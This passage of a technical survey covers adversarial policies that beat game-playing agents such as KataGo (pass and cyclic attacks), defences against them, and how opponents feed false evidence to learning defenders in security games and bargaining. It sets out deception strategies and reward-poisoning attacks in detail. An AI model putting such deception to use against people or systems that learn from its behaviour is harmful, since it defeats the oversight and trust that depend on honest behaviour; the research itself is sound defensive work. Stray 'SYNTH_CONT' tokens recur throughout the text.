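None of these robots was better than a person at its task, so their weaknesses might have been due to limited skill. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was far stronger than any human and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

The adversary learned by a method much like KataGo's own, except that it played all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Its search also used KataGo's network, instead of its own, to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary therefore had a good model of KataGo, while KataGo's search still modelled its opponent as another KataGo.

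The adversary's usual model of KataGo was still slightly wrong, because it predicted moves from KataGo's network alone, without its search. Simulating the search as well made the model more accurate, but multiplied the adversary's computation by the number of positions KataGo visits per move. The improvement in win rate was sometimes large. When KataGo visited 8 positions per move, the more accurate model raised the first adversary's win rate from 15 to 88 per cent.

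That first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured a small corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the stones stopped the area from counting towards its score. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, which is 0.13 per cent of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo.

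A simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early defeated this attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo surround one of the adversary's groups with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This is called the cyclic attack.

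| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Cyclic adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped it, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

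Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. A later estimate lowered this to 10 per cent. Amateurs could still beat the adversary, so it had not become a better Go player. Letting it search more than 600 positions per move did not improve its results, which suggests it did not rely on looking far ahead.

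At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed a similar attack, approximate best response, which also uses the victim's policy inside its search. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90 per cent of games against a private replica of AlphaZero when the replica played without search, and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, and possibly superhuman.

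People can carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and a co-author of the paper, learned it from the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win. Other people have since used the attack against several more leading programs. The adversary itself transferred less well, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although its search still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo.

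### Retraining against known attacks

One obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it, which Gleave and colleagues tried with the runner. Training only against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its skill against an ordinary blocker. Mixing in ordinary games mostly avoided this, although the ordinary blocker still won about ten percentage points more often than before the retraining. Repeating the attack on the retrained runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

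Several attackers add another difficulty. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining assumes the victim knows how many adversarial agents it will face. The victim's robustness collapses if the attackers retrain and their number changes. An existing defence against tampering with an agent's environment also had no effect on these attacks.

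KataGo's developers began retraining it in December 2022, starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the table, an attacker's training compute includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

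| KataGo version or defence | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's training cost as a share of the victim's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | 512 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 network | 65,536 | Cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 network | 4,096 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | Cyclic | 9% | 56% |
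| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | New cyclic | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Last round's cyclic | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Last round's cyclic | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 512 | Original cyclic | 393% | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% |

#### More practice with dangerous positions

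The December 2023 and May 2024 networks came from KataGo's own training, which by then included more examples of the attack. The May 2024 network, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, had received this training for about 17 months. To beat it, they trained an earlier adversary for about 290 more GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the GPU-days used to train the network.

In another attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids this, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as input, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

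#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat the current victim and training the victim to resist it. The victim played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary at 256 visits, but the last adversary could still beat the final victim.

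An attacker trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, also found a cyclic attack, but it won only 4 per cent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made the victim harder to attack. It also made the victim weaker overall, and the victim lost 66 per cent of games to the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

#### A different kind of network

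For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the problem came from KataGo's convolutional network, which reads a position by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. The team trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of top humans.

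The retrained adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at twice that search budget. Some shares in the table exceed 100 per cent because the new program had received relatively little training. Adapting the adversary took less additional training than the program itself had received. In separate work, Wu and colleagues found that a hybrid of the two kinds of network resisted cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable.

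A person can easily defend against these attacks. In a cyclic attack, the defender only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring, and amateurs manage this nearly every time. The defended programs could learn to resist one version of the attack without learning this general rule. Attackers beat them again by making small changes to the group inside, which make little difference to a person.

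Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Finding new attacks to train on used 18 times as much computing as the defence during the nine rounds. Methods that find weaknesses with less computing could therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one called MADRID, which searches for situations where an existing agent does badly, rather than training an attacker.

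### Training against a population

Developers can train an agent against many different opponents before anyone attacks it. Czempin and Gleave alternated between training a main agent against a population of opponents and training each opponent against the main agent. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. Czempin and Gleave then attacked the trained main agent with new adversaries.

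In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. One agent trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps, but new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform it. Adversaries also eventually beat an agent trained against 80 opponents. They needed almost twice as long to do so, but training that agent had used 81 times as much experience in total.

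In the other game, Simple Push, training with two opponents was enough to protect the agent. An "aggressor" in this game tries to work out which of two landmarks its opponent is defending. Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful adversary in the original game, so they let the agents send each other messages. The messages had no effect on movement or reward, and an ideal player would have ignored the ones it received. But with 50 or more possible messages, an adversary could beat an aggressor trained by self-play. Against an aggressor trained with two opponents, a new adversary did about as well as an ordinary opponent did against the self-play aggressor.

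It is an open question how many opponents an agent would need to train against in a harder game. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number depends more on how many distinct strategies the game allows than on its size, but results from two small games aren't enough to show whether this is true.

#### Self-play, populations and exploiters compared

*Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), compares several ways of training agents to be hard to exploit. Fictitious self-play trains against the average of an opponent's past policies, and its neural version uses a network to imitate that average. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a pool of policies for each player, compute a Nash equilibrium among them, and add a best response to the other player's equilibrium mix.

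Nash-DQN changes how a single agent learns. It estimates the value $Q(s,a,b)$ of every pair of actions by the two players and updates this estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\sum_{a,b}\mu(a)\,\nu(b)\,Q(s',a,b)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the players' probabilities of choosing each action there. This assumes that the opponent will choose the mix that hurts the agent most. A second version adds a dedicated exploiter, a network that learns to beat the main agent during training and so shows it where it is weak.

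The comparison used six two-player video games. Once the policies were trained and frozen, a new attacker learned to play against each one. The table shows the attacker's highest average score against the best policy from each method, so lower scores are better for the policy.

| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
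| Slime Volley | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Boxing | 99.5 | 93.7 | 24.5 | 66.9 | −90.3 | 28.3 |
| Double Dunk | 3.8 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 7.0 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Pong | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | −3.3 | −1.5 |
| Tennis | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Surround | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A true best response would average at least 0 in these symmetric games, so a negative score means the attacker failed to find one. With more training, an attacker started to beat Nash-DQN in Double Dunk. Even so, Nash-DQN was the hardest to exploit in five of the six games. Adding the dedicated exploiter made the agent harder to exploit only in Slime Volley.

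The results were much worse in the more complicated fighting game *Street Fighter*. Ding and colleagues compared five two-player training methods by their ratings in games against each other and by how often a new attacker could beat them. Their independent learners used PPO, and one version updated the two players at different speeds. Another method, league training, uses a population containing main agents and two kinds of exploiter, one that looks for weaknesses in the main agents and one that looks for weaknesses in the whole population.

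| Method | Best rating (left / right player) | New attacker's win rate (left / right player) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced the highest-rated agent on the left side, and PSRO produced the highest-rated agent on the right, but an attacker could beat these agents nearly as often as it could beat the much lower-rated ones. An agent trained only against the game's built-in opponents lost 99 per cent of games to its attacker, so training against other learners helped only a little. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

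### A wrong assumption or a misread position?

Self-play agents may lose to weak but unusual opponents because they rely on a wrong assumption about how opponents behave, or because their networks misread certain positions. The two faults can produce similar behaviour. In Boxing, some self-play agents learned to hide in a corner. Ding points out that this works reasonably well against opponents that can't find them there, but an attacker that learned to reach the corner won easily. A wrong assumption about opponents seems to explain this failure best, because hiding was a sensible policy against the opponents the agents had met.

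There is more evidence of misreading for the robots. With the masked runner, changing only the input prevented almost every loss to the adversary. Simple Push is an even cleaner test, because its messages could affect the result only through the victim network's response to them. But training with just two opponents largely fixed that problem, so a misreading can persist because the training opponents never expose it.

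The evidence from Go is harder to interpret. In games that KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the end, and often until one move before it lost the ring. KataGo seems to have misread the board, but its network learned to predict the results of games between two copies of KataGo. If both copies overlook the capture, the estimate could be right for self-play and wrong only against the adversary.

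Starting self-play from cyclic positions gives KataGo practice in situations it would rarely have reached by itself. If it had lost only because its usual opponents never created these positions, this practice should have fixed most of the problem. KataGo did learn to beat the original adversary, but not slightly different versions of the same attack. This suggests that its network had not learned a general way to recognise when a ring is in danger.

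Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on a cyclic position with its activity on a position that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. Retraining on cyclic positions changed the same channels. These results link the weakness to a specific part of the network's processing, though they do not show how that part came to work as it does.

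Convolution is unlikely to be the cause, because the vision transformer also lost. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. If so, the two faults are connected, because the assumption about opponents allows the misreading to persist. But all their programs had learned Go mainly through self-play, so their experiments could not test this directly.

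Researchers could test whether self-play causes this weakness by training a strong Go program against a varied population from the beginning and then attacking it. A second test would leave KataGo's network unchanged but use the adversary's real policy to predict replies in its search. If KataGo then avoided the trap with little extra search, the main problem would be its wrong model of the opponent. If it still built the ring of stones and lost it, the main problem would be how its network evaluates the position.

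## How can an opponent model be fed false evidence?

KataGo lost because its training had not prepared it for opponents like the cyclic adversary. A system that studies its actual opponent might avoid that mistake, but the opponent controls the behaviour the system learns from. An opponent that knows it is being studied can behave misleadingly while the system learns, and later exploit the resulting errors.

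### When does faking pay?

An agent that acts out of character to mislead an opponent's model usually has to pass up its best immediate move. The deception is worthwhile when the later gain is larger than this immediate loss.

The type-based learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is easy to mislead. It starts by assigning equal probability to "reciprocator" and "defector", and cooperates as long as the probability it assigns to "reciprocator" is above 0.42.

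An opponent that always defects earns 4 points in the first round. The learner's probability that the opponent is a reciprocator then drops to 0.1, so the learner starts defecting, and the opponent earns 1 point a round from then on. A deceiver does better by alternating between cooperation and defection. Each cooperative move raises the probability to 0.9, and each defection only lowers it to 0.5, so the learner keeps cooperating indefinitely. The deceiver averages 3.5 points a round and the learner 1.5. When the deceiver cooperates, it earns 3 points instead of 4, but it then earns 4 instead of 1 in the next round.

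Spoofing in financial markets, where traders place orders they intend to cancel, works in a similar way.

### Lying about payoffs

Researchers have studied this kind of deception closely in security games. A defender has more targets than guards and sets the probability of guarding each one. The attacker watches the patrols, estimates these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender moves first, so its benchmark is the Stackelberg value. Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling systems based on such games.

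A defender that doesn't know what the attacker values can try several patrol patterns and see which target the attacker chooses each time. The attacker can mislead the defender by choosing the targets that an attacker with different payoffs would choose. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) calls this imitative follower deception.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from attacking a guarded target. The attacker can pretend that A is also worth only 1 to it.

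| Attacker's behaviour | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Pretends A is worth 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |

An honest attacker prefers A until the guard spends more than 75 per cent of the time there, but the pretender has to switch to B at 50 per cent. If the defender tests a pattern with the guard at A 60 per cent of the time, the pretender attacks B and earns 0.6 on average, instead of the 1.2 it could have earned from A. It loses at most 1 point per test and later gains an extra 0.75 a round from the lie, so it makes up the losses from ten tests within 14 rounds. Gan and colleagues leave these losses out of their analysis because they expect learning to be short compared with the play that follows, which is a reasonable assumption here.

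#### Why the defender ends up learning nothing

The 50–50 split is the defender's maximin strategy, which gives it the best worst-case result. The defender could have calculated it from its own payoffs without observing the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker that can imitate any payoffs can always get its best possible result by inducing the defender to play a maximin strategy.

The defender can guarantee itself the maximin value, so it never settles on a plan it expects will earn less. Any target it expects the attacker to choose must have enough protection to give the defender at least that value. A maximin strategy can give each target exactly this minimum protection, or none if the target needs none. The attacker can't do better than to get the defender to play this strategy and then attack its own favourite target.

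If the defender's maximin strategy gives every target some but not full protection, every optimal lie by the attacker leads the defender to play that strategy. One such lie is to pretend the game is zero-sum. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019) also finds that attackers want to appear strictly opposed to the defender, and notes that this does not hold in Stackelberg games generally.

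The false evidence takes away everything the defender stood to gain by learning, but it can't push the defender's payoff below its maximin value. In other settings, a false model can do more harm.

### Committing to a response for every type

The defender's mistake was to play the best response to whatever it learned. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender instead commit in advance to a rule that assigns a patrol plan to each type of attacker it might learn, and let the attacker know the rule. The attacker then effectively reports a type through its behaviour during learning, and it chooses the type that will earn it the most.

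In the example, suppose the defender's rule for an attacker that values both targets at 1 is to guard A 50 per cent of the time and B 49 per cent. An attacker of that type would now choose B, so the pretender must also choose B to keep up the pretence. It earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by being honest. The disadvantage for the defender is that its guard is idle 1 per cent of the time against an attacker that really has those payoffs.

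This works only if the attacker keeps up its pretence after the learning phase, as Gan and colleagues assume. An attacker that instead attacked A would earn 1.5 on average until the defender noticed.

To compare rules, they use the following ratio, with the payoffs shifted so that none is negative:

$$\text{efficiency} = \min_{\theta}\; \frac{\text{defender's payoff when type } \theta \text{ makes its best report}}{\text{defender's payoff when type } \theta \text{ is honest}}$$

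If the two types in the example are the only ones possible, a defender that ignores manipulation has an efficiency of 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The rule with the idle guard has an efficiency of 0.98. For any finite list of types, Gan and colleagues' algorithm finds the best rule in polynomial time, and under that rule every type does best by being honest. Finding the best rule is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

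A simpler method is available for lists that are infinite or unknown. When several targets are equally attractive to the reported type, the defender makes tiny changes to its patrols to steer the attack among them at random, favouring those where an attack would hurt the defender least. An honest attacker is indifferent among these targets, but a pretender can no longer count on being steered to its favourite. In the example, this lowers the pretender's average from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than it would get by being honest.

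Gan and colleagues tested these methods on randomly generated games. When the attacker types were also random, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. It lost heavily when the list also included a single zero-sum type, an attacker that wants exactly the opposite of what the defender wants, because every attacker then had a good type to imitate. The best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of this loss. The result is a problem for defenders because a zero-sum type is an obvious one to include.

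### Pretending to be careless

A defender may know what an attacker wants but not how reliably the attacker pursues it. Many systems for this case assume noisy rationality and estimate the rationality parameter $\beta$ from past attacks. *Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker can manipulate this estimate. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

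| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard target 1** | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| **Guard target 2** | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

An honest attacker always prefers target 1, so the defender guards it and earns 10 a round while the attacker earns 1. If the attacker instead chooses targets by tossing a coin, the defender infers that $\beta = 0$. Guarding target 1 would now earn the defender an average of −45 a round because of the heavy losses at target 2, so it guards target 2 and averages −9.5, while the attacker averages 4.5. If the attacker then always chose target 1 while the defender still guarded target 2, the attacker would earn 10 a round and the defender −20.

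This deception does not work in a zero-sum game. For any value of $\beta$, the defender chooses the defence that minimises the payoff of an attacker with that value. Against any given defence, a careless attacker earns no more than a rational one, so the attacker does best by playing honestly. In randomly generated games with 20 to 100 targets, attackers gained significantly by faking $\beta$, usually by imitating a low value, but gained less as the games came closer to zero-sum.

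Nguyen, Vu and colleagues also have the defender commit to a response for every value of $\beta$ it might learn. The defender picks one value it wants the attacker to imitate and plays a defence that benefits itself at that value. At every other value, it plays the defence that minimises the attacker's payoff. In the experiments, this greatly raised the defender's payoff, and attackers chose values of $\beta$ close to 10, the highest allowed, which means they acted almost rationally.

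However, the threat can hurt the defender if the attacker really is careless. In the two-target game, the rule has the defender guard target 1 even when it learns that $\beta = 0$, because this limits a random attacker's payoff to 0.5 a round. A deceiver would see that faking is pointless. An attacker that truly chooses at random won't change its behaviour, and the defender averages −45 against it instead of −9.5.

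### One liar in a crowd

Park rangers usually cannot tell which poacher set a snare, so they often fit one model to all the attacks. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) studies the case where one attacker is a rational deceiver and the rest are honest but imperfectly rational. All the attackers have the same payoffs, which the defender knows. The defender estimates a single $\beta$ from the combined data and plans its patrols around it. The deceiver controls only its own attacks, but it can choose them to distort the estimate and then act rationally once the new patrols begin.

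Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, give the condition that makes this possible. With one patrol pattern, the standard estimate of $\beta$ satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_i z_i\, U_i}{\sum_i z_i} = \sum_i q_i(\beta)\, U_i$$

where $z_i$ is the number of attacks on target $i$, $U_i$ is what an attacker expects to earn there, and $q_i(\beta)$ is the model's probability of an attack on it. The fitted model therefore predicts the same average payoff as the attacks in the data. By attacking poor targets, the deceiver lowers that average and makes the whole population look less rational.

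Suppose an attacker expects to earn 1 from one target and 0 from another. Honest attackers with $\beta = 2$ make 100 attacks, and a deceiver adds 25, a fifth of the 125 attacks in total.

| Deceiver's attacks | Total on the better target | Total on the worse target | Estimated $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 12 | 1.99 |
| 25 on the worse target | 88 | 37 | 0.87 |
| 25 on the better target | 113 | 12 | 2.24 |

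The deceiver can more than halve the estimate but can hardly raise it, because the honest attackers already choose the better target most of the time. To push the estimate as low as possible, the deceiver must give up 25 points of payoff.

Finding the best lie is harder in a full game because the deceiver has to anticipate both the defender's estimate and the patrols based on it. Nguyen, Sinha and He solve this with a gradient method. In their experiments, a deceiver that controlled only part of the data substantially changed the estimate, with significant gains for itself and losses for the defender.

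#### Working back to the honest attackers

Butler and colleagues correct for the deception by finding which true values of $\beta$ could have led an optimal deceiver to produce the observed estimate. These values form an interval whose ends rise with the estimate, so a binary search can find it. When there are few attacks, chance also affects the data, so the method repeats the search with different random samples and keeps the smallest interval that covers all the results. The defender then prepares for the worst value in the interval and for a fully rational attacker, weighted by the deceiver's share of the attacks.

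The experiments used five patrol patterns and 50 honest attacks against each, with every result averaged over more than 200 games. The defender's payoff fell as the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, steeply without the correction and much more gradually with it. The deceiver's own payoff even fell as its share grew, because the defender knew the share and prepared for more rational attacks.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the defender knows what fraction of the snares a deceiver set. Rangers who cannot tell whose snare they have found are unlikely to know this. The method also assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender. An attacker that expected the correction could choose a different lie. Butler and colleagues describe this as the next level in a hierarchy of reasoning, but they do not pursue it.

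### Deceiving an agent that reasons about beliefs

A defender can also misjudge how deeply its opponent reasons. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) models cyber defence with a human defender as a level-1 player and an attacking bot as level-0, so the defender is certain that the bot reasons less deeply than the defender does. This is an assumption of the paper, not a finding from its data. If a bot did reason about the defender, no opponent in the defender's model would match it.

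*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) examines what an opponent can do with such an advantage. Its agents are interactive POMDPs, which assign probabilities to models of each other. In each of the main experiment's 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money, in steps of 0.1, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

The receiver considers three types of sender. Two start with low offers and raise them after a refusal, up to a limit that depends on the type. The third makes random offers. The receiver does best by refusing low offers from the first two types until the offers stop rising, and by accepting every offer from the random sender, because refusing would not change its next offer.

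A sender that can simulate the receiver's reasoning pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the other two types would almost never make, so the receiver becomes confident that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence of the same length. The receiver therefore never corrects its belief and accepts the low offers. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's payoffs.

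#### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can notice that the results don't fit what it expects, even though it cannot work out what the sender is doing. Twelve random offers should add up to about 6 units, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. One offer of 0.5 followed by eleven of 0.1 adds up to 1.6, which is four standard deviations below the expected total.

Alon and colleagues give the receiver two tests, which it runs for each type after every round:

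- **Behaviour:** would this type have produced a record like this one? For types whose offers depend on earlier rounds, the receiver simulates many records and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A real record that compresses much better than the simulated ones probably contains too much repetition.
- **Reward:** is the receiver's total within the range it would expect from this type?

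The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails a test. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops relying on its beliefs. In a zero-sum game it plays the minimax strategy, which assumes the opponent will do whatever hurts the receiver most. In the bargaining game it refuses every offer from then on, which leaves both players with nothing.

Albrecht and Stone described agents that test their models and fall back on a cautious policy. The threat of this response also gives the sender a reason to avoid triggering it, and the sender can predict what will do so by simulating the receiver. In the experiments, the sender still pretended to be random but made more varied and more generous offers. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

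A lower ratio doesn't always increase the receiver's reward. Some settings cut that reward by more than half compared with having no alarm, because the sender eventually preferred to end the relationship. A sender that needed to keep at least half the money played only when the tests were lenient. Alon and colleagues describe the outcome as fairer but possibly less lucrative. They report similar findings in a zero-sum game where only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies.

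#### The cost of suspecting an honest partner

Alon and colleagues also paired the receiver with a truly random sender. With strict settings, the alarm often went off anyway, and the receiver refused everything that followed. If this happens after four rounds, the receiver loses about 4 of the 6 units it could have expected.

The receiver is more likely to make such mistakes because it repeats its tests every round and never reinstates a rejected type. If each of 12 tests wrongly rejected an honest partner 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong rejection would be 46 per cent. The actual tests overlap, so the chance would be lower for the same error rate.

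The threat also has no value against a random sender. A deceiver changes its offers because it can foresee the refusal, but a random sender doesn't, so the receiver loses money by refusing. No single combination of settings worked best against the random sender and both kinds of deceiver, and a receiver cannot tune its tests on deceivers it cannot model.

Other harmless partners could also set off the alarm, such as one that makes an occasional mistake or one whose habits differ slightly from the receiver's assumptions. Even an unexpectedly generous partner could set it off, unless the receiver tests only for low rewards. Alon and colleagues compare the overreaction to paranoia. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well the model fits and, where the players can communicate, giving a warning before refusing for good. A receiver that came to trust its partner again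 would lose less to false alarms, but a deceiver could also exploit that renewed trust.

### Neural models that learn from context

The victims in these experiments estimated one number or chose from a short list of types. Neural systems that identify an opponent from the history of play have no such list for an engineer to inspect, but they also rely on the opponent's past moves. An opponent could presumably mislead them by imitating a style from their training and then playing differently.

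A possible defence is to train the learner against deceivers. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for a related problem, where an attacker falsifies some of the rewards in the record that an in-context learner takes as input. The method samples a set of tasks and trains a separate attacker for each one alongside the learner. The learner's objective is to maximise its true rewards, so it has to learn how much to rely on the record.

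The same approach could work for falsified moves, but an opponent that fakes its own behaviour usually sacrifices some reward, whereas an attacker that edits a record doesn't have to play badly. Training would need to include this loss, or the learner might become suspicious of behaviour that a deceiver would lose too much by imitating. The trained deceivers would also cover only some of the possible deceptions, and the defended Go programs still lost to new variations of attacks they had trained against.

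## How far can an agent act on its model without becoming exploitable?

A false model does harm only if the agent acts on it, so an agent that distrusts its model can limit how far the model changes its play. In a two-player zero-sum game, it can fall back on an equilibrium policy, which earns at least the value of the game against any opponent but may earn no more than that against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability one third only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every round until the opponent switched to scissors, after which it would lose every round.

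An agent can punish some mistakes without taking any risk. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives an example from tic-tac-toe, where opening in the centre or in a corner leads to a draw with perfect play. If the opponent answers the centre opening well but the corner opening badly, the agent should open in a corner, and it gives up nothing if it has misjudged the opponent. The hard cases are mistakes that an agent can punish only by leaving equilibrium play.

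Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much an agent can win or lose by acting on its model in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million recorded hands each, by counting how often the program took each action in each kind of situation. They then computed a best response to each model and played it against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy. They give the results in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

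Against a weak program called A60, the best response won 2,170 millibets a hand, while the equilibrium strategy won only 93. But the same best response lost between 305 and 701 millibets a hand to every other opponent. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though it was weak.

### Capping the worst case

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposes limiting how much the agent can lose. A strategy is ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game, which means that its exploitability is at most ε. The agent plays the ε-safe strategy that does best against its model.

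Suppose the model predicts that the opponent always plays rock, and ε is 0.1. The best ε-safe strategy starts from equal probabilities and moves 0.1 from scissors to paper. On average, it wins 0.2 a round if the model is right and loses 0.1 a round against the best counter-strategy.

A fixed ε is too cautious when the model works and too generous when it fails, so McCracken and Bowling adjust it after every round:

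$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + V(\pi_t, a_t) - v$$

Here $v$ is the value of the game, $V(\pi_t, a_t)$ is the expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the move the opponent actually made, and $f$ is an allowance that shrinks over time. The agent takes larger risks after doing well and smaller ones after doing badly. Its expected total for the match can't fall short of $v$ per round by more than the sum of the allowances. With $f(t) = 1/t$, as in the paper's rock-paper-scissors experiments, the shortfall is at most about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

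They tested the rule on 24 programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition, using each program's suggested move as the model. Every program played 1,000 rounds against each of its 24 rivals. For comparison, they also used exponential weights to choose between the program's move and a random one. The table shows average total scores for three of the programs.

| Program | Original | With the ε rule | With exponential weights |
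|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The ε rule significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and did not significantly lower any. Exponential weights helped 12 programs but significantly hurt five of the stronger ones. The ε rule stopped Peterbot from losing heavily but did not make it better at predicting its rivals. A program could still do worse in individual matches with the rule. Knucklehead, for example, won an average of 803 points from Peterbot without the rule and only 279 with it.

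### Assuming the model is right some of the time

Searching directly for the best ε-safe strategy took too much computation for a game like poker, so Johanson and colleagues developed the restricted Nash response. They change the game so that a hidden random draw before each hand forces the opponent to follow the model $m$ with probability $p$ and otherwise lets it play freely. Existing poker solvers can find an equilibrium of this modified game, and the agent plays its side of that equilibrium.

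When the opponent is free, it does whatever hurts the agent most. The agent's strategy $\sigma$ therefore maximises

$$p\, u(\sigma, m) + (1-p)\, \min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')$$

where $u$ is the agent's expected payoff. If some other strategy were just as safe and earned more against the model, it would score higher on this formula. Hence no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than a restricted Nash response does.

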